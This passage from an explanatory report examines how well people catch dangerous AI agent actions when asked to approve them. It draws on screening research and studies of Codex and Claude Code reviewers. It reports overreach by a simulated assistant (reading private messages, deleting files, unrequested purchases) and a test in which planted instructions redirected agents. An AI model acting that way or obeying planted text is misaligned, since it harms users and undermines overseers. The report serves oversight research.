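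Those three minutes would probably annoy a developer more than they would a screener, who has to inspect the bag anyway. A planted request interrupts the developer's work for an action that nobody proposed, and the developer can switch approval off. Planted requests would also have to fit the agent's current task, or approvers could learn to recognise them and keep approving everything else.

Incentives differ too. Missing a planted request harms nobody, so someone who knows which requests are real has no reason to flag the real ones more readily. Airports give screeners a reason by attaching consequences to the tests. An employer could do the same, but people who use an agent for their own projects have no one to hold them accountable.

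Even if planted requests changed nobody's behaviour, they would provide measurements that approval logs can't. One a week would give about 50 results a year for each approver. For someone who catches 13.6% of them, the standard error would be about five percentage points, which is small enough to tell a poor approver from a good one. Together with the approver's denials of ordinary requests, the results would also give estimates of d′ and c.

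### Planted cases compared with a second reader

Planting test cases takes time that an organisation could spend on a second opinion. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports two experiments that compare the two approaches. The experiments were modelled on practice in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third decides when the first two disagree.

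In the two-reader version, both members of a pair searched every image for a target that appeared in 4% of them. In the planted version, only one person searched each image, which freed enough time to add many images that all contained a target. These raised the share of images with a target to 44%, and participants got feedback after each one. The researchers told participants about the planted images, because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists. In both versions, other participants reviewed some of the searchers' answers before they became final.

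When the target was a letter T in visual noise, participants probably caught more targets with the planted version (odds of about nine to one), but they probably raised more false alarms too (six to one). The odds that it improved their sensitivity were only about three to one. In the second experiment, the targets were fuzzy discs that looked more like tumours. Participants again probably caught more of them with the planted version, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity was no better.

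The researchers had hoped to propose a clinical trial but recommended against one. Each experiment had only seven pairs of searchers, none with medical training. The workload was also less equal than the number of images suggests. In the first experiment, people took 22.8 seconds to decide that a target was absent in the planted version and 13.5 seconds in the two-reader version.

Planted requests might likewise lead approvers to stop more of the agent's legitimate work, because many dangerous commands resemble harmless ones, as the fuzzy discs resembled their background. The extra refusals may be worthwhile when the agent asks to delete a database but not when it asks to edit a file.

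### Two approvers for one request

How much a second approver helps depends on whether the two people miss the same requests. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers using the simplest display denied 45% of dangerous requests and 8.3% of harmless ones. If two such approvers made independent errors and either could block a request, together they would stop 1 − 0.55², or 70%, of the dangerous requests and 16% of the harmless ones. A single approver with the same ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones could also stop 70% by denying requests more readily, but would then deny about 23% of the harmless ones. If the two approvers always missed the same requests, however, adding the second would not stop any more dangerous ones.

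Experiments disagree about how much a second searcher helps. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that when one searcher missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) reports a later laboratory study of mammograms in which pairs missed significantly fewer cancers than individuals. It also describes an experiment in which people missed fewer targets when each looked for a different type than when everyone looked for everything. Two approvers could divide the work this way, with one checking what an action might destroy and the other checking where it sends data.

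A second reader who knows the first one's answer may go along with it. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI system with second readers who followed a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI. People may therefore be reluctant to overrule a colleague, which is a reason to have both approvers answer before either sees the other's decision. Overall, though, fewer final decisions were correct when the AI read first (80.8%, compared with 85.0% when a human did), because the AI wrongly flagged more healthy patients.

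Two radiologists see the same image and answer the same question, but a second approver wasn't there when the user gave the agent its task. The second approver may spot a command that is dangerous in any project, but not know that the user meant only the branches on their own computer. The agent also has to wait until a colleague is free. A second approver is therefore most practical for a small number of irreversible actions, and needs to see the user's instructions as well as the command.

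### Making people slow down

Making people search for longer has mostly not helped them find rare targets, though it should if they miss those targets because they give up too soon. Enforced delays didn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect, and neither did showing half the items first and the rest a second later. Becker and colleagues report that using eye tracking to show people which parts of an image they hadn't yet looked at neither made the search more thorough nor reduced the effect.

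Video-recording people while they searched improved detection overall but didn't narrow the gap between rare and common targets. Psychologists therefore don't count it as reducing the low-prevalence effect, though it might still satisfy an employer who wants fewer misses. The equivalent for approvers would be a reminder that someone may review their decisions. However, Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and still approved most of the dangerous commands.

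Letting people take back an answer doesn't reliably help either. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) reported that it removed most misses, but Peltier and Becker note that other teams failed to replicate this, and that one of the original researchers later reported a low-prevalence effect himself. Giving approvers a few seconds to cancel a command before it runs would still add only a short delay, but it can help only those who realise their mistake almost at once.

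### Rewards

In one early experiment, rewarding correct answers and penalizing misses restored detection of rare targets, but two later studies contradicted this. Hadjipanayi and colleagues had people search for three possible targets under time pressure, with 36 participants in each experiment. When rarer targets earned more points towards a £25 lottery, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same, but the rewards didn't cancel the effect of rarity.

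The formula for the ideal criterion suggests why a modest reward isn't enough. When the prevalence of dangerous requests falls from 10% to 1%, the odds that a request is harmless rise from 9:1 to 99:1. For the ideal criterion to stay the same, the penalty for a miss would have to become 11 times as large relative to the penalty for a false alarm.

To reward approvers for good decisions, an employer would have to know which requests were dangerous. Real misses may stay hidden for weeks, so in practice the reward would depend on planted requests. The employer would also need to penalize denials of harmless requests, because an approver paid only for catching dangerous ones would earn the most by denying everything.

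### Discouraging feedback, pledges and appeals

Cheaper ways of motivating people have had mixed results. In the five experiments of *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) had people without medical training search 500 images, 4% of which contained a target. They compared each group of 20 with another that received no such motivation.

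| What people were told or asked to do | Images | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told they missed about 40% of cancers and most people missed 20% | Mammograms | Fell | Rose |
| Told they did worse than most on both misses and false alarms | Mammograms | No clear change | Rose |
| Signed a pledge to search as well as they could | Letters | Fell | No clear change |
| Signed the same pledge | Mammograms | No clear change | No clear change |
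| Read that careful searching might help save lives | Mammograms | Fell | No clear change |

The feedback in the first two rows was invented. In the first experiment, it lowered people's criterion and left their sensitivity unchanged. Telling people they were doing slightly better than average had no effect on either kind of error. Self-reported effort was a poor guide to results, since those who received the bad news rated their effort lower than the others but missed the fewest cancers.

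Kunar and colleagues suggest that the pledge helped in the letter task because people had no other reason to care about it, whereas they already had a reason to care about finding cancer. But the appeal to save lives reduced misses in the same mammogram task, so people's motivation can't have been at its limit. With only 20 people in each group, one of these results could also be due to chance.

A company that gave its staff invented miss rates would lose their trust when they found out. The true figures are discouraging enough, since 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. The company could show approvers that figure beside their own results on planted requests. It's unclear whether the effect would last, because these experiments covered a single session and an approver may work with an agent for years.

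Reminding approvers of the stakes seems most useful when they have little at stake themselves, as with Anthropic's testers or a contractor working on somebody else's system. A developer whose own files are at risk already has a reason to care, and may respond better to a reminder of what could happen to colleagues' work.

### Training on harmless items

Screeners usually learn what threats look like, but threats vary widely and most bags contain the same few kinds of harmless object. Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, tested training on harmless objects instead, using 60 novices. One group sorted X-ray images of threats into categories, such as knives or grenades. Another sorted only harmless items, and a third sorted both. Everyone received feedback on 196 images and then judged 168 packed bags,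 half of which contained a threat.

Novices who had trained on harmless items were better at telling bags with threats from bags without them than novices who had trained on threats. Their sensitivity (d′) was 1.34 compared with 0.81 on bags that contained at most one harmless item from the training, so the advantage didn't depend on recognising particular objects from the practice images. On the other bags, it was 1.55 compared with 1.17. Novices who had trained on both harmless items and threats also did better than those who had trained on threats alone.

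The groups also differed in criterion. Each was biased towards reporting the type of item it had studied, so people trained on harmless items leaned towards calling a bag safe. That bias could lead to more missed threats when threats are rare, because rarity also makes people more likely to call a bag safe. The study did not test this, since half of its test bags were dangerous. The instructions may also have contributed to the results, because the researchers told one group to treat unfamiliar items as dangerous and the other to treat them as safe.

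A new user of a coding agent could practise on ordinary requests by saying what each command does and finding out whether they were right. Approvers already see thousands of harmless requests, but they learn little by clicking past them because nothing tests their understanding. Even with practice, people could get better at noticing unfamiliar commands but still miss a familiar one used in the wrong place, because a command's danger depends on the task.

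### Choosing people who search well

If improving searchers is hard, an employer could look for better ones. People differ greatly in how well they search. In an earlier study of 40 people, three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. Peltier and Becker gave 141 students a series of short tests and a search task in which 10% of displays contained a target. Five measures together explained more than half of the variation in how well the students searched: visual working memory, sustained attention, control of attention, introversion, and performance on a similar task in which half the displays contained a target.

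The last of these was the strongest predictor of performance on rare targets. The correlation was 0.67, which by itself accounts for about 45% of the variation, so a short test with many targets can replace thousands of trials with few. Good searchers caught more targets without raising more false alarms, and they took longer before answering that no target was present. Since forcing people to wait has helped so little, the extra time is probably a result of careful searching rather than its cause.

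A company could give prospective approvers a similar test, with half of the requests dangerous. This would be worthwhile if some people catch most dangers and others almost none, but Anthropic gave each tester only one command, so its results can't show whether people differ this much. The person who approves an agent's action is usually whoever is using the agent, so selection makes sense only where a company appoints people to review high-risk actions. Skill at finding letters also may not carry over to reading commands.

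### Aids that mark suspicious areas

Radiologists have used computer-aided detection for decades. Software marks areas of an image that might contain cancer, and the radiologist decides what to do. An approval request could similarly highlight the riskiest line of a script. A large 2015 study of American mammography centres found that such software didn't improve screening, although newer systems are more accurate.

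The main difficulty is over-reliance. People miss fewer of the cancers that an aid marks than they would without it, but more of the cancers it fails to mark. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested whether different wording would help. In four experiments, 152 students searched mammograms, 10% of which showed cancer. A simulated aid flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images by displaying either "Cancer Present" or the less certain "Cancer Likely" beside them. In two of the experiments, it also labelled every unflagged image "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

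People relied more on the aid when its wording was definite and when it commented on every image. Yet they missed the fewest cancers overall when the aid showed "Cancer Present" only on suspicious images. False alarms were about the same in all four experiments. A definite warning can increase reliance and still reduce misses, because people are more likely to act on the cancers the aid finds.

The advantage of the definite wording is less certain than the advantage of showing no message on images that seem healthy. In one of the experiments with "Cancer Likely", students missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Every group had an aid, so the results don't show whether any of the four messages was better than none. For approval requests, the results suggest warning people about suspicious actions and not adding a reassuring "no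 risk found" to the rest.

People may also agree with an aid in order to protect themselves. In an experiment with chest X-rays, five radiologists read the same 90 images four times, first unaided and then with advice they believed came from an AI system. When the advice wrongly called a healthy image abnormal, they recommended an unnecessary scan 86.0% of the time if they thought the patient's file would keep the AI's opinion, and 80.5% if they thought the hospital would delete it. They did so 51.4% of the time when unaided.

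The difference between keeping the opinion and deleting it was statistically significant but small, about two of 40 readings. When the advice wrongly called a cancer normal, misses rose from 2.7% unaided to 33.0% with a kept opinion and 26.7% with a deleted one. Chance could explain the gap between the last two figures. The bad advice clearly did much more harm than the record of it. Still, an approver whose company logs every disagreement with an automated reviewer might hesitate for the same reason.

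### What people do when the aid is silent

Eye tracking offers some evidence of how over-reliance works. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British breast screening programme read 60 mammograms twice, first alone and then, six weeks later, with help from a commercial AI system. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed.

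For those 14 cancers, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% with the AI's help. Their eyes also paused on the images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) attributes the missed cancers to reduced search effort. But a 6% drop in the pause rate is small beside a 32-point drop in detection. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it, which would be a decision error rather than a search error.

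False warnings did less damage. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39%, compared with 21% when they worked alone. But extra marks slowed them down, raising the median reading time from 25 seconds for images with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

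The AI got half the cases in that study wrong, a far higher share than in a clinic. AI support can help when the mix of cases is more ordinary. In a 2025 experiment, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half with cancer. They were more accurate with AI support and spent more time looking at the areas that contained cancers, according to RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms*. The share of cancers they caught, their false alarms and their reading time showed no clear difference, so the gain was probably modest.

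Whether an aid reduces misses overall depends on how many dangers it flags. Let s be the share it flags, G the number of percentage points by which the catch rate rises for those, and L the number by which it falls for the rest. The aid breaks even when

s × G = (1 − s) × L

The table applies this to approvers. The middle column assumes they lose 32 points when the aid flags nothing, as the mammogram readers did. The last column assumes they catch 13.6% of dangers without help, as Anthropic's testers did, and none when the aid flags nothing.

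| Share of dangers flagged | Gain needed if silence costs 32 points | Gain needed if silence costs 13.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 89%, as auto mode did with Anthropic's commands | 4 points | 2 points |
| 67%, as in Patterson and Kunar's experiments | 16 points | 7 points |
| 19%, as auto mode did with deliberately ambiguous tasks | Impossible | 58 points |

Over-reliance therefore does little harm when an aid finds nearly everything, or when the approver would have caught little anyway. It matters most for careful approvers reviewing ambiguous tasks. They may have information the aid lacks, so if they trust it when it flags nothing, they can miss dangers they would have caught on their own.

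Radiologists traditionally guard against this by reading the image before they switch the aid on. Patterson and Kunar cite laboratory research in which people detected more cancers that way than when they saw the aid's marks from the start. An approver could likewise choose "allow" or "deny" before seeing any warning, then reconsider after seeing it. Someone who clicks "allow" by reflex would be no less protected, because the warning would still arrive before the command runs, but they would have to answer twice whenever one appeared.

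## Does asking people less often make them catch more?

Even when an aid marks suspicious actions, a person still has to answer every request. Software could instead handle routine actions itself and send only the rest to a person. In response to a consultation by NIST, the US standards agency, Microsoft recommended sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to a human reviewer, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

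### Attention as a limited budget

One reason to ask people less often is that each routine request uses up attention they may need later for a dangerous one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a person who gets five requests a day with one who gets five hundred. The first can read each request carefully, while the second is probably clicking "approve" by the three-hundredth.

The paper simulates this with a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests. Each further request lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. Software scores 125 actions for risk and sends the riskiest to the reviewer.

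| Requests before the reviewer starts to tire | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer is worse in every row, but that follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires, and nobody has fitted the fatigue curve to real people. The reviewers who agreed only moderately about which of the 125 actions were risky were AI models playing three personas. Better support comes from the New York clinicians, who were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit.

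The other reason to ask less is that filtering out harmless requests makes dangerous ones more common among those that remain. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous, and software handles nine in ten of the harmless ones without asking. The approver then sees about 105 requests, and prevalence rises from 0.5% to 4.8%. An approver with a d′ of 2 should lower their criterion by 1.15 under the formula for the ideal criterion, which would raise a 13.6% catch rate to 52%.

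People may adjust much less than that. The mammogram readers' criterion moved only about a seventh as far as it should have under the formula. An approver who adjusted that little would go from catching 13.6% of the dangers they were shown to about 17%. If the filter let more than about a fifth of dangers run without asking, the approver would catch fewer in total than before.

### One simulated day, three ways of asking

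In August 2026, Yan tested whether people catch more when they receive fewer approval requests. The 113 participants were US residents from outside the software industry, and each supervised an assistant through the same scripted day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

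Some participants decided whether to approve or deny each action. For others, an AI model had already sorted the actions into those to allow and those to refer to the participant. It couldn't block any. It allowed eight actions and referred ten, including all seven cases of overreach.

A third group wrote standing rules before the day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five of the 18 actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

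| | Asked every time | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked overall | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The automated review provides the most direct evidence on the argument for fewer requests. It cut the number of requests almost in half and raised the share that were overreach from 39% to 70%. Participants also knew that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of. If they had lowered their criterion to the value the formula gives, they would have blocked about 83% of the overreach. Instead they blocked slightly less than people who answered every request. That difference could be due to chance. Chance could also have hidden a small benefit,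 but not one as large as the formula predicts.

The filter may have left people with harder decisions. The three necessary actions that still reached them were moving a promotional email to the trash, booking the ride and deleting a duplicate itinerary. All three involved spending or deletion, as did much of the overreach. The published averages imply that participants with the filter denied about 11% of these three actions, whereas people who answered every request denied 5.9% of necessary actions. Filtering out obviously harmless requests raises the prevalence of overreach but can also lower people's sensitivity on the requests that remain.

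Even so, the experiment doesn't settle what would happen in ordinary coding. The study took about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to tire, and overreach was common even without the filter. Asking less often could help much more when someone would otherwise review hundreds of requests a day, almost none of them dangerous.

### Why people who wrote rules approved more

After Yan adjusted for differences among actions and their order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than asking every time (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Standing rules could easily have saved no time compared with asking every time.

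Most of the rules left the decision to participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 of the 245 cases of overreach back to participants, who approved 133 of them. "Never" rules blocked another 31, and 15 ran under "allow" rules. Together, the rules and participants' denials blocked 97 cases, or about 40% of all overreach. That share would have been about 61% if participants had denied the 199 requests as often as people who answered every request did, so the whole shortfall came from what participants approved when the assistant asked.

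The 39.6% already counts everything the "never" rules blocked, so the gap can't have arisen because the most cautious people chose "never" and left the requests to more permissive people. One popular action didn't cause the gap either. All 31 rule-writers who got a request to call the airport approved it, but without that action they still approved 61% of the overreach they saw, compared with 32% for people asked every time.

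Before the simulated day, everyone said how the assistant should handle eight example situations. Adjusting for those answers barely changed the gap between the rule-writers and the automated-review group, so the gap probably isn't explained by rule-writers being more permissive from the start. Rule-writers also approved 24 of the 56 requests to allow the kind of thing they had earlier said the assistant should never do.

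Writing a rule may have made people more willing to approve requests. Someone who has told an assistant to ask before spending money, and then sees it ask, has evidence that it follows instructions. They may also feel that they have already dealt with safety. These explanations are guesses, because Yan didn't collect people's reasons. Participants reported feeling in control in all three designs, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well a design protects them.

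People chose "ask" partly because a single rule for spending has to cover both a ride the user needs and a lounge pass they don't. When people had given different answers to the two examples in a category, they chose "ask" in 53 of 66 cases. Mixed categories don't explain every "ask" rule, though. Every private-data action in the experiment was overreach, so "never" would not have blocked anything legitimate, but people had to write the rule before they knew which actions would come up, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

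The standing-rules group had only 35 members, and Yan didn't assign all of them at random. After the first 100 submissions, recruitment continued for that group alone, which added 19 of the 35. Among participants who were assigned at random, the gap between the standing-rules group and the group asked every time was 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2), so the extra recruitment didn't create the result, but that comparison includes only 16 people from the standing-rules group. The designs also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show which feature caused the extra approvals.

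Rules could do worse in real use because software has to recognise which actions they cover. In the experiment, Yan assigned the categories by hand. In a separate simulation, an AI model assigned them from tool descriptions, and a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and stopped 4% that it shouldn't have.

More specific rules might make people willing to decide in advance. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals and propose a narrow rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones. An interface could also show people which future actions they would still have to review under an "ask" rule.

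### Automated reviewers in everyday use

The automated reviewers in Codex and Claude Code can block an action themselves, so they can make agents safer even if people never get better at catching danger. The model in Yan's experiment couldn't block actions.

Automated reviewers also interrupt people far less. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with its reviewer than under manual approval. In their snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer denied seven. The agent then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under its previous default.

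OpenAI's reviewer did well on the company's own test cases. Trębacz and colleagues report that it also caught 96.1% of cases in a harder monitoring test, in which it could object to any action in a sequence. Its 99.3% catch rate for planted instructions falls to 90.2% when the count includes destructive deletions and data tampering. The researchers say most of the additional misses weren't serious.

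A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs suggests weaker protection. The testers tried to redirect agents by planting instructions in material the agents read. Attacks on an OpenAI model succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Codex's reviewer on, so the reviewer prevented about 70% of the successes. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer soon afterwards. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode's reviewer adds.

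Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's published comparison of flagged sessions from ordinary use. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that scored at least 7 out of 10 for severity appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

The comparison is limited because users chose their own settings, and also because the figures are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety system also flags attempts that auto mode blocks, auto mode could have many more flagged sessions in which nothing went wrong. For example, if each mode had 1,000 sessions, with 20 flagged in manual mode and 53 in auto mode, the two modes would have about the same amount of serious harm. Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged sessions in each mode, so readers can't tell whether auto mode reduced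 harm per session.

The company nevertheless changed the default for most users. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that from 14 August new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode, unless the user had chosen another default. On 22 October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps, starting the following week. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

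Some customers already divide the work this way. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks every action by hand when an agent works on production systems. An engineering manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Both examples come from a company's publicity about its satisfied customers, so they show that the arrangement is workable but not how many dangers it catches.

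Codex leaves some decisions to the user regardless of its reviewer. For example, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the user still has to approve access to an application on their computer before an agent can operate it.

Nobody has published data on how well people answer the few requests that remain. They might read a rare request closely, or they might assume that software has already removed anything serious, as radiologists sometimes did with computer aids. Planting requests with known errors among the real ones could show which they do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting errors and removing output targets that discourage careful reading.

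### When a request is worth reading

Reading a request takes time, and it helps only if the request is dangerous and the reader notices. Let r be the time spent reading, p the chance that the request is dangerous, H the catch rate and L the time lost if a danger gets through. On average, reading saves p × H × L, so it pays when

p > r / (H × L)

The table assumes 30 seconds of reading. The first catch rate comes from Anthropic's testers, and the second from the volunteers who used the ledger display in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

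| Loss if the danger gets through | Reading pays above, at a 13.6% catch rate | Reading pays above, at a 75.8% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 37% | 6.6% |
| 10 hours | 0.61% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 hours | 0.0061% | 0.0011% |

If a dangerous request would cause a 10-hour loss, a typical tester should read requests only if at least one in about 160 is dangerous. Someone with the catch rate from the ledger experiment should read them if at least one in about 900 is. The second figure is probably optimistic, because half the requests in that experiment were harmful and people catch less when danger is rare.

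The rule also leaves out false alarms. People with the ledger denied 14.2% of harmless requests. If each mistaken denial wastes two minutes, that adds an average of 17 seconds per request and raises the threshold from 0.11% to about 0.17%.

OpenAI's snapshot gives a rough idea of how often real requests are dangerous. The estimates here assume that the seven actions its reviewer denied were all dangerous, that the reviewer catches 90.3% of dangers, and that nothing inside the sandbox could do harm. On those assumptions, about 0.08% of all 10,000 actions were dangerous, which is too few to justify reading them all to prevent 10-hour losses. About 1.1% of the 720 actions that left the sandbox were dangerous, which is enough to justify reading them at either catch rate. After the reviewer removed its seven, about 0.11% of the remaining 713 were dangerous. Reading those would roughly break even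 for the better approver but waste the typical tester's time.

For a 1,000-hour loss, however, reading would be worth the time in all three cases. This supports Anthropic's advice to keep checking changes to production systems, although an approver who catches 13.6% of dangers still misses most of them.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, develops a similar model for checking AI-written drafts. It treats checking as a search, in which the chance of finding an error that is there after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. If an error costs c minutes when it escapes and R minutes to repair when the checker finds it, checking pays only when the share of drafts with an error exceeds

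q† = κ / (c − R)

With κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 minutes and c at 10 hours, q† is 0.85%. This is close to the 0.61% for approvals because 30 seconds of reading at a 13.6% catch rate comes to 3.7 minutes per danger caught, which is close to κ.

The model also gives the best time to spend checking a draft, κ × ln(q/q†), where q is the chance of error. That time is less than a minute when the chance is 1% and about nine minutes when it is 5%. If a filter leaves approvers with fewer but riskier requests, they should spend much longer on each. Otherwise the filter saves time, but the dangerous requests get no more attention than before.

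A person who follows this rule lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts whatever the AI's error rate, until that rate falls below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile. Until then, a more accurate AI saves checking time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that escape. Underestimating the AI's error rate wastes more time than overestimating it. If checking is worthwhile at both the true and the believed rate, someone who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall. Someone who overestimates the rate tenfold loses only seven minutes.

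Lijo tested the effect of trust on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer checked financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When its instructions gave the true rate, it missed none. When they gave the rate as 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the 40. Asking it to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped.

People rarely know the true rate either, and learning it takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that danger is rarer than a given threshold, a person needs an unbroken run of harmless requests about as long as three divided by that threshold, which is about 490 requests for 0.61% and 2,700 for 0.11%. Someone must have verified that each one was harmless, so a history of quick approvals doesn't count.

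### Choosing the moment to check

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, study a different form of the question: when to interrupt a task with many steps. They first watched eight people use commercial agents. When a result looked wrong, the participants usually went back to the start, looked for the first bad step, corrected it and waited while the agent redid the rest.

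Frequent checks take time, but late checks make errors slower to find and leave more work to redo. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time. The model compares these delays for every possible checkpoint, working backwards from the end of the task to find the fastest schedule. That schedule has more checkpoints where the agent is less reliable.

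In an experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents doing shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The model's checkpoints cut the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds when people checked only at the end to 229 seconds. They cut the time by about 29% when errors came early and 2% when errors came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when errors came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the checkpoints.

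So asking more often can help when the alternative is to ask once, at the end. But Zhou and colleagues measured time, not the share of dangers people caught, and their model assumes that a person who checks will notice any error. People failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials with commercial agents. The model also assumes that the agent can redo a bad step, but redoing a step doesn't fix a leaked password. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

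People may misjudge when to check. Participants wanted fewer checkpoints for tasks they considered easy, such as filling a shopping cart, but agents often failed at that task.

### Approving plans and undoing actions

A person can approve many actions at once by reviewing a plan before the agent begins. According to Anthropic, the agent in Claude Code's plan mode can study a project but normally can't edit it until the user approves a plan. When the agent presents a plan, the user can let auto mode review the work, choose to approve each edit individually, or send the agent back to planning. People reject plans much more often than single actions, though partly for reasons unrelated to safety.

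A plan spreads the reading time over the whole task. Suppose a plan takes five minutes to read and covers 50 actions, each with a 0.11% chance of being dangerous. The task then has about a 5% chance of including a dangerous action. If a reader notices half of the dangers visible in a plan, and each one caught saves 10 hours, reading the plan saves time overall if it reveals at least about a third of all dangers.

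We don't know whether plans reveal that many. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study in which people could edit an agent's plan before it acted, notes that a high-quality plan may still be wrong. A plan can show that the agent has misunderstood the goal, for example if it includes deleting branches on the shared server when the user meant only their own. It can't show a mistake the agent will make later, or a command it will choose after an unexpected error. Plan approval is therefore suited to catching misunderstandings, and the actions that follow still need some other protection.

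Making actions reversible reduces the need to catch mistakes beforehand. If undoing a mistake takes ten minutes, a typical tester should read a request only when the chance of danger exceeds 37%. Yan suggests letting reversible actions proceed after a short countdown and allowing the person to cancel or undo them, though that helps only if the person notices the mistake in time.

Undoing a command also doesn't always undo its effects. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the examples of restoring a local file after a release has gone out and cancelling a command after it has copied data. It recommends requiring more evidence and independent review for actions that are harder to repair.

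*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how reversible they are, and uses the classes to decide when to ask for approval. On records of earlier agent runs, this system would have requested approval for the harmful action in all 29 runs where an attack had succeeded. A simpler rule, based on whether an action reads or writes, would have done so in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the system would have made only nine more requests than the simpler rule.

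That is a far better way to choose which requests to ask about, but it doesn't improve people's answers. If people denied 13.6% of those requests, they would stop about four of the 29 attacks instead of two or three. The classes are also open to dispute. When a reviewer with AI assistance rated 148 tools, only 75 ratings matched the system's.

People could also become less careful if an agent's actions are easy to undo. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that users may have less reason to monitor their agents if someone else bears the cost of undoing mistakes.
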